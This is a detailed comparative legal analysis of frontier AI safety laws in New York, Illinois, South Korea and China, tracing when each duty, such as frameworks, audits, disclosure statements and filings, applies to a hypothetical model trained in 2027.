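Hochul made the amendment a condition of approving the original bill, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. She and legislative leaders had already agreed on its main points when she signed the bill in December (Loring 2026, *New York's RAISE Act*). The amendment was meant to bring New York's law closer to California's, which was then less than three months old.

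Following California's law lets a developer write one framework and one transparency report for both states. That benefit explains the shared definitions better than it explains why New York dropped its bar on deployment. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents (72 hours) and added a disclosure statement that California does not have, so it could have kept the bar as well.

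The bar would have been the only limit on risk in the three states' laws that developers did not write for themselves, but it is less clear how often it would have stopped a dangerous model. The Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction. But developers only had to keep their test results, not send them to anyone, so officials would usually have needed a whistleblower or an incident to learn that a model was dangerous. A judge would then have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant. The bar would probably have worked mainly through the threat of a fine after a dangerous model was released, which might still have made companies more careful. The amended act lowers the fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and no longer mentions injunctions.

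### What the amendment did to the timing

Under the December version, the most important date for the example model would have been 10 June 2027, when the developer's staff start using it. By then, the developer would have had to put its protocol and safeguards in place and judge whether the risk was unreasonable. The law would have covered this model if its main training run cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. The run takes 84 million chip-hours, so any price above about $1.19 per chip-hour would have been enough.

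The amendment moved some duties earlier and others later. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, covers companies that have started to train a frontier model, whereas the December version covered only those that had already trained one. The example developer therefore needs a published framework on 1 February 2027, 129 days before it would have needed a protocol under the December version. But no public document has to discuss this particular model until the transparency report, which is due by 19 August, 70 days after internal use begins.

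The amended act does not require a decision about the model on 10 June. Its rules on internal use are slightly stricter versions of California's. The framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, and the company must provide quarterly internal-use summaries unless the state agrees to a different schedule. But the amended act dropped the first bill's whistleblower protections.

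### The disclosure statement

Section 1428 is New York's main addition to the California template. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of administering the law. Such a company therefore breaks the law if it trains a frontier model in the state before filing.

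The statement itself is modest. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires companies to renew it every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially. It lists:

- the company's names
- its main address and its offices in New York
- three people whom officials can contact
- its larger owners

A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the past five years. A publicly traded company must name only owners of 50% or more, and many public companies will have no such owner.

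The act does not require the statement to include a model's size, its training dates or its risks. The statement is about the company, so a developer can train several models under one filing. For an established developer, the statement may be almost two years old when a new training run begins. It will help officials reach the right person during an incident, but they won't learn from it that a new model is coming.

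The act gives officials no express power to refuse a complete statement, so developers must register but do not need approval. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. If the example developer trained in New York without filing, the fines could reach $199,000 by the day of release. The Attorney General might also seek up to $1 million, because the act separately penalises large developers for failing to transmit a required document.

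The RAISE Act's section on daily fines refers to a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines, and Illinois copied the mistake in SB 315. A court would presumably take the term to mean a large frontier developer's model.

Section 1428 also bears on whether a model still in training counts as a frontier model, which California's law leaves open. New York uses the same definition, but its rule about developing frontier models would achieve little if a model became one only late in its development. The case for including models still in training is therefore stronger in New York than in California.

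### New York's new office

The amended act is to be implemented by the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers. DIGIT got its first full-time employee in September 2026, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. On 10 November it opened an online portal where large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

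A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Hochul has also launched a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital funding. Chip Dispatch reported that the centre will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The centre could matter more than the statement, because a published framework is of little use if no official has the expertise to find its weak points.

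DIGIT can also make rules, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It may consider new reporting or publication requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency", such as requiring companies to send it their frameworks. It also decides the form and required contents of the disclosure statement.

DIGIT could try to use these powers to require notice of large training runs. The rulemaking power is broad enough to give the office a fair argument, though a company might object that the legislature wanted only a statement about ownership and contacts. The office would have a much weaker case for ordering technical safeguards, because the act's examples of additional rules all concern information. Hochul said in September that the state could require a "kill switch", according to Spangler, but that would probably need a new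 law.

### Which Illinois duties start in 2027

SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) finds it very similar to the California and New York laws in scope and substance, with the prominent exception of its audits.

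Law firms disagree about when SB 315's duties begin. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill was signed, gives 2028 as the start date for transparency reporting and audits. Wilson Sonsini gives 2028 only for the framework and the audits, and 2027 for most other duties.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* supports Wilson Sonsini's account. Only the framework and audit requirements start on 1 January 2028. The ban on developing a model without a disclosure statement starts on 1 January 2027. The duties to publish transparency reports, summarise internal-use assessments, report incidents and protect whistleblowers have no separate start date, so they begin when the act takes effect, also on 1 January 2027.

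This order creates a small problem in the first year. A large developer's transparency report must summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, but Illinois does not require a framework until 2028. A company without one could argue that it has nothing to summarise. The example developer can't make that argument, because California and New York both require it to have a framework from 1 February 2027.

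Illinois also dropped the words "intends to use" from California's definition of a frontier developer. Its definition covers a person who trains a frontier model, or initiates its training, "using computing power" that meets the threshold. On a strict reading, the example developer does not qualify until its total passes 10^26 FLOP on 25 April 2027. But that reading would leave the reference to initiating training with almost no purpose, so 1 February is the safer date to plan for.

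A few other changes make the rules stricter than California's. Companies must publish the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format and renew their disclosure statements every year. Illinois also amended its general whistleblower law to protect any employee who reports a violation in good faith, while SB 53 protects only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents.

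Illinois would let a company satisfy the whole act by following a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent, provided the federal law also requires independent audits. New York would accept a federal substitute only for incident reporting.

### The yearly audit

The audit requirement in SB 315 comes almost word for word from the RAISE Act's first bill, which New York abandoned. A company must hire a third party to audit its compliance every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Illinois modeled its disclosure statement on New York's final law. The template that New York adopted for consistency evidently left room for additional requirements, such as the audit.

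The auditor checks whether the company has followed the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. The audit does not have to cover incident reports, whistleblower protections or the disclosure statement, which are in other sections.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the act as a move from transparency to independent verification. The auditor verifies compliance, however, not safety. Suppose the example developer promises in its framework to test for biological weapons knowledge before any extensive internal use. The auditor can check whether the developer ran the test on time and acted on the result. If the framework includes no such test, the developer can pass the audit without running one.

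Under fairly strict independence rules, neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. There may not be many such firms. California's planned registry of AI auditors could help, since the first steps towards it are due a month before the Illinois duty begins.

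The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read those versions on the premises and take no copies. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the law and assess the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Both offices can ask for access to the report, but the company may withhold trade secrets and other sensitive passages.

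The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit and doesn't say when in the year the company must hire the auditor. If any day in 2028 is allowed, the example developer could wait until 31 December to hire one, more than 16 months after releasing its model.

### Audits by the calendar and reports at release

The transparency report describes one model at its public release. An audit covers the company's conduct over a longer period, so it can find failures unrelated to a release. For example, staff may have used a new model for months without the assessments the framework requires, or left its weights on poorly protected servers. The company may also have stopped following part of its framework after a change of management.

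An audit can also cover a model that the developer never releases. Suppose the example developer finishes a second frontier model in January 2028, uses it only to write training code, and retires it in September. The developer never has to publish a transparency report on that model, but an auditor who starts work in October could still ask how the developer assessed the model's risks and secured its weights.

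But an audit may come too late to prevent harm. A developer that finishes one audit in January and releases a dangerous model in February might not have another audit until the following year. The transparency report is published by the day of release, so researchers can immediately question the company's risk assessments, and customers can decide not to use the model.

The two duties also support each other. In August 2027, nobody outside the example developer may be able to tell whether its transparency report describes the tests accurately. An auditor with access to the test records might find out in 2028, and the developer knows this when it writes the report. The audit therefore partly provides the systematic compliance check that California's law lacks.

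Neither duty requires anyone outside the company to examine a model before its staff start using it. New York's first bill and the law signed in December 2025 didn't require an outside examination either, but they did require the developer to decide before internal use whether the risk was unreasonable.

### The example model in New York and Illinois

Suppose the example developer has no earlier frontier model, employs a few engineers in each state who work on this one, and sends its internal-use summaries at the end of each quarter. If it finishes assessing internal use before 10 June, the main dates are:

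| Duty | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| File the disclosure statement and pay | By 1 February 2027 | By 1 February 2027, or 25 April on the strict reading |
| Publish and follow a framework | 1 February 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Send the first summary on internal use | 30 June 2027 | 30 June 2027 |
| Publish the transparency report | By 19 August 2027 | By 19 August 2027 |
| Hire an independent auditor | No such duty | From 1 January 2028 |
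| Renew the disclosure statement | 1 February 2029 | 1 February 2028 |

New York's registration deadline of 1 January 2027 applies to companies that already have a frontier model, but not to this developer, which only becomes a large frontier developer when training starts a month later. The 90-day period in Illinois makes no difference here because it ends on 2 May 2027, or in July on the strict reading, well before the audit duty begins for anyone.

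## South Korea's AI Basic Act: safety duties above a compute threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act uses the same compute threshold as the US state laws, 10^26 FLOP, but a model must also meet two other conditions before its developer has any safety duties. When the Act took effect on 22 January 2026, the government believed that no existing model qualified, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. The developer of a qualifying model must manage risks throughout the model's life, including training. These duties probably start only when the developer offers the model in South Korea, and the government may not see the results until three months later.

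Much of the Act promotes the AI industry, with articles on data centres, start-ups and training data (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026, official translation). Its rules for companies cover three kinds of AI. Companies must label the output of generative AI. They have further duties for high-impact AI, which is used for sensitive purposes such as health care or loan decisions. The third kind is high-performance AI, the Korean term for something close to frontier models, and the safety duties in Article 32 apply only to this kind.

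The Act leaves the compute threshold to an enforcement decree and the methods of compliance to a notice from the ministry. The ministry was still consulting on a draft of that notice in August 2026. Its existing guidelines explain the duties in detail but do not bind companies.

### Three conditions at once

Article 32 applies only if a model meets all three conditions, which BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026) lists:

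- its training used at least 10^26 FLOP in total
- its developer built it, and operates it, with the most advanced AI technology
- it poses a risk of widespread and significant impact on human life, physical safety and fundamental rights

BSA, a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, also writes at one point that any AI above the compute threshold will qualify. This conflicts with its own list of three conditions, and other accounts of the guidelines agree that all three are necessary. Some English summaries, including the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, describe the threshold as operations per second, but it is a total number of operations, as in the American laws.

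Under the draft notice, the total includes all computation related to training, such as fine-tuning and data preprocessing. Developers may leave out computation that made no substantial contribution to the model's capabilities. BSA complains that the draft does not define "substantial".

Counting data processing could bring the date forward slightly. If the example developer used 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP to filter its training text with a smaller model, its total would pass 10^26 FLOP on 23 April 2027 instead of 25 April.

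The other two conditions require more judgement. The standard for "most advanced" presumably changes over time, so a model might qualify in 2027 while an equally large one released in 2029 does not. The EU's rules presume that a model above their compute threshold qualifies, but the Korean conditions seem to include no such presumption. Korea's threshold is ten times higher than the EU's.

It is also unclear whether the model or the system built on it has to meet the conditions. The Act mainly regulates AI systems, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, but training compute is a property of a model. BSA points out that companies can build one model into hundreds of systems, such as chatbots and translation apps. It wants the ministry to confirm that the duties apply to the model, which would presumably let a developer do one assessment instead of many.

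### What the developer must do

Article 32 requires the developer to manage the model's risks, prepare for incidents and send the results to the ministry. The guidelines describe what these duties involve, as Eichen explains in *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

The developer draws on research, past incidents and red-team tests to identify risks such as errors, bias, security flaws and ways to misuse the model. A group independent of the development, business and marketing teams then assesses how severe and likely each risk is, and how well the company can manage it. The developer must update these assessments every quarter, twice as often as the EU code requires for model reports. It must then reduce the risks, get its plans approved at a level that depends on how serious the risk is, and repeat the assessment to check that the measures worked.

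To prepare for incidents, the developer defines what counts as one, watches for warning signs and sets up a dedicated response team. Eichen's examples include loss of control, harmful output and the exposure of personal information. The developer must tell the ministry within 24 hours of learning of an incident and later report on its response and the outcome.

The developer must submit the results of both duties within three months of determining that its model meets the three conditions. If a modification increases the risk, or the developer discovers a new risk, it must send an update within one month. These duties do not require the developer to get the ministry's approval before a release.

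### Models that nobody in Korea can use yet

Eichen describes an AI developer under the Act as a company that "develops and provides" AI. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), a note by a Korean law firm, likewise describes the rules as applying when a company provides generative, high-impact or high-performance AI. Therefore, a start-up that has trained a very large model but has not offered any AI to anyone probably has no duties under Article 32.

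The example developer is a harder case because it already sells other models in Korea. It is an AI developer under the Act before the new model exists, so one could argue that Article 32 applies to every model it trains above the threshold, released or not. The requirement to manage risk across the AI's life cycle supports this argument, since BSA understands the life cycle to include development and training.

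The wording of the second condition suggests the opposite, because a model still in training is not yet in operation, though one that staff use every day might be. The developer's location also matters. The Act applies to conduct abroad when that conduct affects the Korean market, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. Engineers in California who use an unreleased model don't obviously affect that market. A Korean company doing the same in Seoul could not use this defence, but it could still argue that it had not provided the model to anyone.

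The duties for the example model most likely start with its release in Korea on 19 August 2027. This reading fits the advice that the US government's International Trade Administration gives American companies in *South Korea AI Basic Act*, which is to deal with the Act when they enter the Korean market and to assess their compliance before launch.

The model should meet the other two conditions by then. It is a large developer's new flagship, and a company that accepts the EU's systemic-risk classification would find it awkward to tell Seoul that the same model poses no widespread risk. The deadline for the results depends on when the developer makes its determination:

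| Event on the day of the determination | Date in 2027 | Results due |
|---|---|---|
| Total passes 10^26 FLOP | 25 April | 25 July |
| Internal use starts | 10 June | 10 September |
| Release in Korea | 19 August | 19 November |

The first two rows show readings in which Article 32 already applies to unreleased models. Only the first would give the ministry the results before release. On the most likely reading, Koreans could use the model for three months before the ministry learned how the developer had assessed it. The EU code, by contrast, normally requires the model report by the day of release.

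The developer still has to prepare much earlier, because without records from February to May it cannot easily explain in November how it managed risks during training. The three months run from the developer's own determination, so a company could postpone the deadline by delaying that determination unless the ministry sets a date for it.

### Customers who modify a model

A company that substantially modifies someone else's model can take over the duties. Eichen lists several changes that qualify under the guidelines, including fine-tuning that alters the model's purpose or risks, changing its architecture, and building it into a high-impact system. Under the draft notice, a company whose changes bring a model under Article 32 would take on all the duties.

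This could produce odd results near the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and a customer adds 10^25 FLOP of further training, bringing the total to 10^26 FLOP. If the ministry considered the change substantial and the model met the other two conditions, the customer would have to manage risks from the original training as well as from its own. The original developer would have no duties under Article 32. Under the EU's guideline of one third of the original compute, the customer would have to add 3 × 10^25 FLOP before it became a provider.

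BSA objects that the customer can't see the original training data or test results. It proposes limiting the customer's duties to the risks that the customer's own changes create. This seems fair to the customer, but then nobody would have to assess the rest of the model. A better rule might also require the original developer to hand over its test results.

### High-impact AI depends on use

Articles 33 to 35 set separate rules for high-impact AI, which apply regardless of training compute. Even a small model can be high-impact if a company uses it in an area the Act lists, such as energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring, loans or school assessment. The company must also consider how seriously the AI could affect people's lives, safety or rights. Under the guidelines, AI is generally not high-impact if a qualified person properly reviews its output and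 makes the final decision.

The timing of the duties for high-impact AI is clearer than in Article 32. A company must check whether its AI is high-impact before providing it, and can ask the ministry to confirm. If the AI is high-impact, the company needs plans for managing risk, explaining results and protecting users, as well as human supervision and records of what it has done. In January 2026 the government thought that no domestic service was high-impact, though highly automated vehicles might be in the future, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

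Suppose a Korean company buys access to the example model in September 2027 and builds a system that rejects loan applications without human review. The company would have to check the system against the high-impact rules before offering it. Eichen notes that a company that builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact system becomes a developer itself, so the Korean company could not leave these duties to the Californian company. Article 32 would apply to the example model whether or not anyone used it for loans.

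### Fines and the grace period

The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), roughly a fiftieth of California's maximum for one violation. Under the high-impact rules, the ministry can fine a company only if it ignores a formal order to correct a violation, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026). The same is probably true of the safety duties. A foreign developer above certain size limits must also appoint a representative in Korea.

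The government has promised not to impose fines for at least a year after the Act took effect, and Asia News Network reports that it may extend this grace period. The lawyer Lee Keun-woo writes in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026), a column on high-impact AI, that the government has also promised to hold back investigations. Lee stresses that companies still have to comply. Eichen says the ministry can issue corrective orders during the grace period, though it may have little basis for them without investigations.

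Unless the government extends the grace period, it could end on 22 January 2027, ten days before the example model's main training run starts. The ministry does not appear to have punished anyone under Article 32 so far.

### Is the bar too high?

Critics attacked the Act from both sides before it took effect. Lee (2025) reported in *S. Korea* that civil society groups called the regulation in the draft decree "virtually non-existent", though they were mainly concerned with high-impact AI. Min made a similar complaint in the title of an opinion piece, *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*. Industry groups said regulation would hurt competitiveness. The technology think tank ITIF called compute thresholds blunt in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) and argued for judging AI by its performance.

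The ministry chose 10^26 FLOP after looking at foreign rules, including the American figure, and at advances in AI. Kim Kyeong-man, its deputy minister for AI policy, said that Korea was starting from "the most basic level of global consensus". In September 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, made an economic argument too, saying that slowing down is a different matter for a country that is still catching up than for a leading one, according to *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지* (박, 2026). However, he also wanted effective brakes on AI.

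These are decent reasons for the compute threshold. It matches California's, so the largest developers already have to track it, and it probably exempts most Korean companies. The reasons are weaker for the other two conditions. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP can afford a risk assessment, and the American states require large developers to have a safety framework whether or not their models are the most advanced.

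Korea uses compute only as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend. But the developer itself judges whether its model meets the other two conditions, and if it decides that the model does not qualify, it has no results to submit. The ministry could then have trouble telling whether no models qualify or companies have chosen not to treat theirs as qualifying. Requiring a short notice for every model above 10^26 FLOP, with the developer's reasons if it claims an exemption, would fix this with little extra work.

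The government's view that no model qualified may also become outdated as training runs grow. A working group the ministry set up in March 2026 is expected to consider whether compute is still a suitable criterion and who should bear the duties. BSA, a member of the group, has asked the ministry to delay the notice until the group finishes.

Since 21 July 2026, amendments to the Act have required public bodies to consider AI products first when buying, and the state to support people who have difficulty using AI, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). These are the only amendments to have taken effect since the Act began to apply, and they do not concern the safety duties.

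Members of the National Assembly proposed larger changes in nine amendment bills introduced between 22 June and 3 August 2026, as 안 (2026) reported in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One bill, from Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine others, would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Like the European Commission's power to designate models, this could extend regulation to a dangerous model that its developer considered exempt. Another bill, from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and eleven others, would require companies to limit an AI agent's permissions in advance.

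On 6 November the national AI strategy committee decided that the government should generally amend existing laws, including the AI Basic Act, before writing new ones, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. The committee made an exception for defence and security, which the Act does not cover and which are to get their own law.

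## China: assessment and filing before a service opens to the public

Before a company opens a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, it must test the service against a national standard and submit it to officials, who run their own tests. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, then issues a filing number or makes the company apply again. The rules have no compute threshold, and they don't require a developer to file before planning a model, training it or using it in-house.

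### Algorithm filing and generative AI filing

Two procedures share the name filing (备案), and a company that opens a chatbot normally needs both.

Algorithm filing, the older requirement, comes from rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect on 1 March 2022. The rules cover algorithms that generate content, as well as those that select news, rank search results and dispatch delivery workers. Articles 24 and 25 require a company to file within ten working days of starting its service, with a self-assessment and a description of the algorithm for publication (DigiChina, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, 2022, a translation published at Stanford University). Officials must grant the filing within 30 working days if the papers are complete. As written, the rules therefore let a company launch before it files, and approval depends only on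 complete paperwork.

In January 2023, China extended algorithm filing to "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated text, images, sound and video. Article 19 of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), translated in the online AI law collection AGORA, also requires "technical supporters" to file. These are companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service. Article 13 requires app stores to check whether a service has its security assessment and filing.

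The legal basis for generative AI filing is Article 17 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA, 2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. The article requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing under the 2022 rules. Regulators built a second filing, which the article doesn't mention, around the security assessment. *Cybersecurity 2026*, by the lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), describes a "dual filing" requirement for generative AI products. Applications that only call an already filed model can use a simpler procedure, local registration (登记).

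| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI filing | Local registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Rules of 2022 and 2023 on algorithms and deep synthesis | Article 17 of the Interim Measures | CAC practice under the Interim Measures |
| Typical user | Any covered service with a recommendation or generative algorithm | A company with its own model | A company whose app calls a filed model |
| Assessment | Self-assessment of the algorithm | Full security assessment report | No security assessment report |

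### Which services count

All three procedures apply only to services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity". This definition comes from 2018 rules on security assessments, which DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018) translates. The definition covers forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos, live streaming and similar services, as well as any other internet service that gives the public a channel for opinions or could incite people to particular activities.

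The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) seems to read the definition broadly. The 133 services that completed generative AI filing in September and October 2026 included three that run on the user's own phone, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). A chatbot that talks to one person at a time is not an obvious fit, since its users can't address each other through it, but it can give millions of people the same account of a political event. A company with a general-purpose chatbot would be unwise to assume that the definition excludes it.

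The main exclusion, in Article 2 of the Interim Measures, covers companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop and use generative AI but have not offered a service to the public in mainland China. Because the exclusion includes use, a Chinese developer's staff can work with an unreleased model every day, for any lawful purpose, without a generative AI filing. The EU AI Act leaves open whether it covers this kind of internal use.

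The line between public and business services is less clear, because the Measures do not define "the public". A developer that sells its model to a bank for the bank's own employees probably falls outside the Measures. However, Article 22 counts API access as providing a service. If the bank built the model into its customer app, the public would be using it, and the model would need a filing. China's treatment of an early-access programme for 50 companies would therefore depend on whether any of them let the public use the model, while California's would depend on whether they were mainly evaluating it.

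The Measures also cover services offered from abroad, which the CAC can have blocked.

### What the company must test

The security assessment follows a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud were among the organisations that drafted it. It is formally a recommended standard, but *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026), a study of the Chinese and British registers, reports that in practice it is the benchmark for filing a large model.

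The standard lists 31 risks, and the company writes its own questions to test for them. The minimum numbers and pass marks below come from CSET's translation of the standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026).

| Test | Questions the company must prepare | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 2,000, covering all 31 risks | 1,000 judged by people and 1,000 by software | 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
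| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 90% threshold applies to the model's output before any further processing, so a company can't reach it by adding a keyword filter to a model that would otherwise fail. The questions that the model should answer must include some about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. A model that refuses to discuss politics at all would therefore exceed the limit of 15 refusals in 300.

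Some requirements apply long before launch. The company must sample every source of training data before collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. It must also manually check a sample of 4,000 items from the finished data, and at least 96% must pass. For security, the standard requires the company to look for hidden backdoors in the model, audit the software it uses to develop the model, and keep the training environment separate from the one that serves users.

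These requirements create a lot of paperwork, but they may discipline companies less than one would expect from the numbers. CSET's translators question how far officials can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

### From the province to Beijing

A guide from Guangzhou, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes the procedure for generative AI filing. A company gets a form from the provincial internet regulator, carries out its assessment, and submits the report with its user agreement, privacy policy, data-labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions. The company also provides two kinds of test account, one with its additional moderation switched on and one without, so that officials can see what an ordinary user would get and what the model does by itself.

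The provincial regulator reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company must revise the documents or change what the model can do, then resubmit. If it passes, the regulator sends the application to the CAC, which reviews the documents again and does its own technical review. A company that fails at this stage must start the filing again.

Neither Article 17 nor the Guangzhou guide sets a deadline for these reviews. Tech Jack Solutions, a commercial site, gives rough estimates of three to six months for generative AI filing, two to three months for local registration, and two to five months or more for algorithm filing. The estimate for algorithm filing is well above the 30 working days in the rules, but that period starts only when the papers are complete. A company with experience of the procedure may be quicker.

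By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed generative AI filing and 955 applications had completed local registration. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. Registrations more than doubled in ten months while filings grew by two thirds, as one would expect if more and more applications rely on the same models. Local registration is lighter because officials have already tested the underlying model. The application must show its users which model it runs on and the filing or registration number.

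### How a filing became an approval

Whether this amounts to licensing is disputed. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* gives the views of two scholars of Chinese AI policy. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many AI firms now only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and need no licence before launch. Matt Sheehan writes that in practice regulators began to treat registration more like licensing.

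For a new model, the Guangzhou guide supports Sheehan. The process amounts to approval because officials test the model, can reject it for what it does, and require the company to change it before trying again. Zhang's description fits local registration better, though even there officials check the application before issuing a number.

The legal texts alone would not produce this result. Article 17 does not require a company to wait for a number, and the 2018 rules require it to submit a security assessment report before launch but not to wait for an answer. Fines under the 2022 rules are also small, from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000). Other sanctions matter more, because few companies could build a mass-market chatbot in China while subject to them. Officials can suspend a service under the Interim Measures, and an app store that finds no filing must act against the app,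 for instance by refusing to list it.

Of the instruments covered so far, only China's requires an official decision before a finished model can be released to the public. The regulator has no statutory deadline for that decision, so a company waiting for an answer can't be sure when it will come.

### The example model from a Chinese developer

Suppose a company in Guangzhou builds the example model on the same schedule. It checks its data sources before the main training run starts on 1 February 2027. The Interim Measures require lawful training data, but that duty matters only if the company later opens a service to the public. The run passes 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP without any legal consequence. The company's staff start using the model on 10 June without a filing.

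If the company begins the filing procedure on 10 June, when post-training ends, and the procedure takes the estimated three to six months, it would receive its filing number between 10 September and 10 December. The release planned for 19 August would then be three weeks to almost four months late. To be sure of the August date, the company would have had to begin by 19 February, less than three weeks into the main training run, when it had no model worth testing.

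| Event | Date in 2027 | Filing duty |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run starts | 1 February | None |
| Total passes 10^26 FLOP | 25 April | None |
| Internal use starts | 10 June | None |
| Company begins generative AI filing | 10 June | Complete before the service opens |
| Company receives its number | 10 September to 10 December, on the commercial estimate | Display the number |
| Algorithm filing | 24 September, if the service opens on 10 September | Within ten working days of opening |

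An established company can also put the new model into a chatbot that already has a filing. The standard requires only an in-house reassessment after an important update. The 2018 rules require a new report before launch if new technology greatly changes a service's influence on public opinion or its power to mobilise people, but the company could argue that a more capable model in the same app changes neither. The CAC listed only one changed filing for September and October 2026, compared with 133 new ones. Either companies file their new models as new services, or they make many updates without a published change to the filing.

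After launch, officials can require the company to explain its training data and algorithms. If the model produces illegal content, the company must stop it, correct the model through further training and report promptly.

### Open-weight releases

The Interim Measures regulate services and have no rule on publishing a model's weights. If the Guangzhou company put the example model's weights online on 10 June and ran no chatbot, it could argue that it was providing a file rather than a service that generates content. A company that downloaded the weights and built a public chatbot would then be the provider. If it modified the model, it would probably need a full filing of its own.

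Officials could apply the deep synthesis rules, under which a developer whose weights power other companies' services might count as a technical supporter and have to make an algorithm filing. The filing would give the CAC information about the model but would not require the 2,000-question test. Technical supporters must also assess tools that can generate faces or voices, or other material that might affect national security, but they may carry out the assessment themselves.

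This is a strange gap in an otherwise demanding system, because the approval procedure covers only the chatbot, and officials can suspend a chatbot but can't recall released weights. Many developers release both, so officials may well have tested a model by the time its weights appear, but the Measures don't require testing to come first.

### Harmful content and catastrophic risk

Most of the 31 risks concern what a model might write. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or separatism, promoting terrorism, and spreading pornography or harmful falsehoods. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial, such as copyright infringement, and seven concern personal rights such as privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

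The list of 31 risks does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. Instructions for a weapon could count as promoting terrorism or endangering national security, but a pass mark averaged over all risks is poorly suited to such dangers, because a 10% failure rate is tolerable only where each bad answer does little harm. Suppose a company prepares the minimum of 50 questions on terrorism in a bank of 2,000. A sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them, so a model that fails every one loses 2.5 percentage points and can still reach the 90% pass mark. In the refusal test, a company that prepares the minimum would have about 12 terrorism questions in a sample of 300, and failing all of them, or 4% of the sample, is also within the allowance. Officials run their own tests and might notice such failures.

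The tests also consist of questions and answers, whereas the incidents of summer 2026 at OpenAI and Anthropic involved agents acting on other people's computers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that China's rules cover generated output more completely than any other regime's rules do, but cover agents "not at all".

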